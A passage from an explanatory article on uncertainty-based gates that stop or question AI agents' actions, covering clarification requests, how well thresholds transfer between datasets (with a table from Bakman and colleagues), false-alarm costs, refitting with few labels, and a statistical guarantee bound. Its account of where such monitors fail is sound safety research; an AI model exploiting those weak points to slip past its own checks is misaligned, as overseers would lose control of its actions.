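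Probability and consequence also don't show why a model is uncertain. In another test, the user's intent was missing for 10 per cent of actions. Asking for clarification when a separate ambiguity score was high cut harmful runs from 19.1 to 8.4 per cent. Rathnasuriya and Yang likewise propose matching the response to the cause of uncertainty in models that write code. Their system would add missing details to the prompt, supply documentation for an unfamiliar library, or split a task that is too hard into smaller ones. Their preliminary results don't cover these responses.

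### Why a threshold may fail elsewhere

In *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) tested whether thresholds transfer between sets of questions. They fitted thresholds on 500 questions to catch a target share of wrong answers, then measured the share caught on 1,000 TriviaQA questions. The table gives the average gap between the target and measured shares for Llama-3-8B, over all targets from 0 to 1.

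| Score | Fitted on TriviaQA | Fitted on Natural Questions | Fitted on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.035 | 0.065 | 0.073 |
| Eigenvalue score | 0.042 | 0.035 | 0.191 |
| P(True) | 0.035 | 0.087 | 0.255 |
| Stated confidence | 0.172 | 0.182 | 0.280 |

A gate meant to catch 60 per cent of errors might catch only about 35 per cent with a gap of 0.255. Semantic entropy was among the most stable of the 19 scores tested, an advantage that the AUROC doesn't reflect. But the test didn't measure whether the number of false alarms changed.

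A gate can become uneconomic on a new task where errors are rarer, even if it catches the same share of them. The gate in the invented example catches 60 per cent of errors and wrongly stops 10 per cent of correct predictions. If only 10 of 1,000 predictions are wrong on the new task, it catches 6 errors and raises 99 false alarms. Fewer than 6 per cent of its alarms are correct, and the break-even error cost rises from 4.2 to 17.5.

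A threshold that gives an acceptable error rate for one model may be too lenient for another. Bakman and colleagues did not test whether thresholds transfer between models, but in Ding's results on science questions, the same level of agreement went with quite different error rates in different models. Further training can also make a threshold too lenient if it makes the model's samples more alike.

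Refitting may not take many labels. Zhang and colleagues cite RAGScope, a gate for answers based on retrieved documents, which transferred poorly between sources but recovered with 100 to 200 labels from the new source. Refitting takes more labels when errors are rare. If 5 per cent of predictions are wrong, 200 labels include only about ten errors, so an estimate that the gate catches 60 per cent of errors has a standard error of about 15 percentage points.

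A guarantee takes more still. Zhang and colleagues allow a threshold only if the average loss $\hat{R}$ on the labelled actions below it, plus a margin for chance, is at most a limit $\epsilon$:

$$\hat{R} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(K/\delta)}{2n}} \le \epsilon.$$

Here $n$ is the number of labelled actions below the threshold, $K$ is the number of thresholds tried, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. With 20 thresholds and $\delta = 0.1$, 500 actions give a margin of 0.073 on a loss scale from 0 to 1. Reducing the margin to 0.01 takes about 26,500 actions. The labelled actions must also be independent and come from the same distribution as the actions the agent will propose, so the guarantee no longer holds when the task changes.

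A developer can generate that many labels for file commands automatically by running the commands in disposable folders. The folders and commands need to resemble the agent's real work, including how often a destination such as `archive` already exists as an ordinary file.
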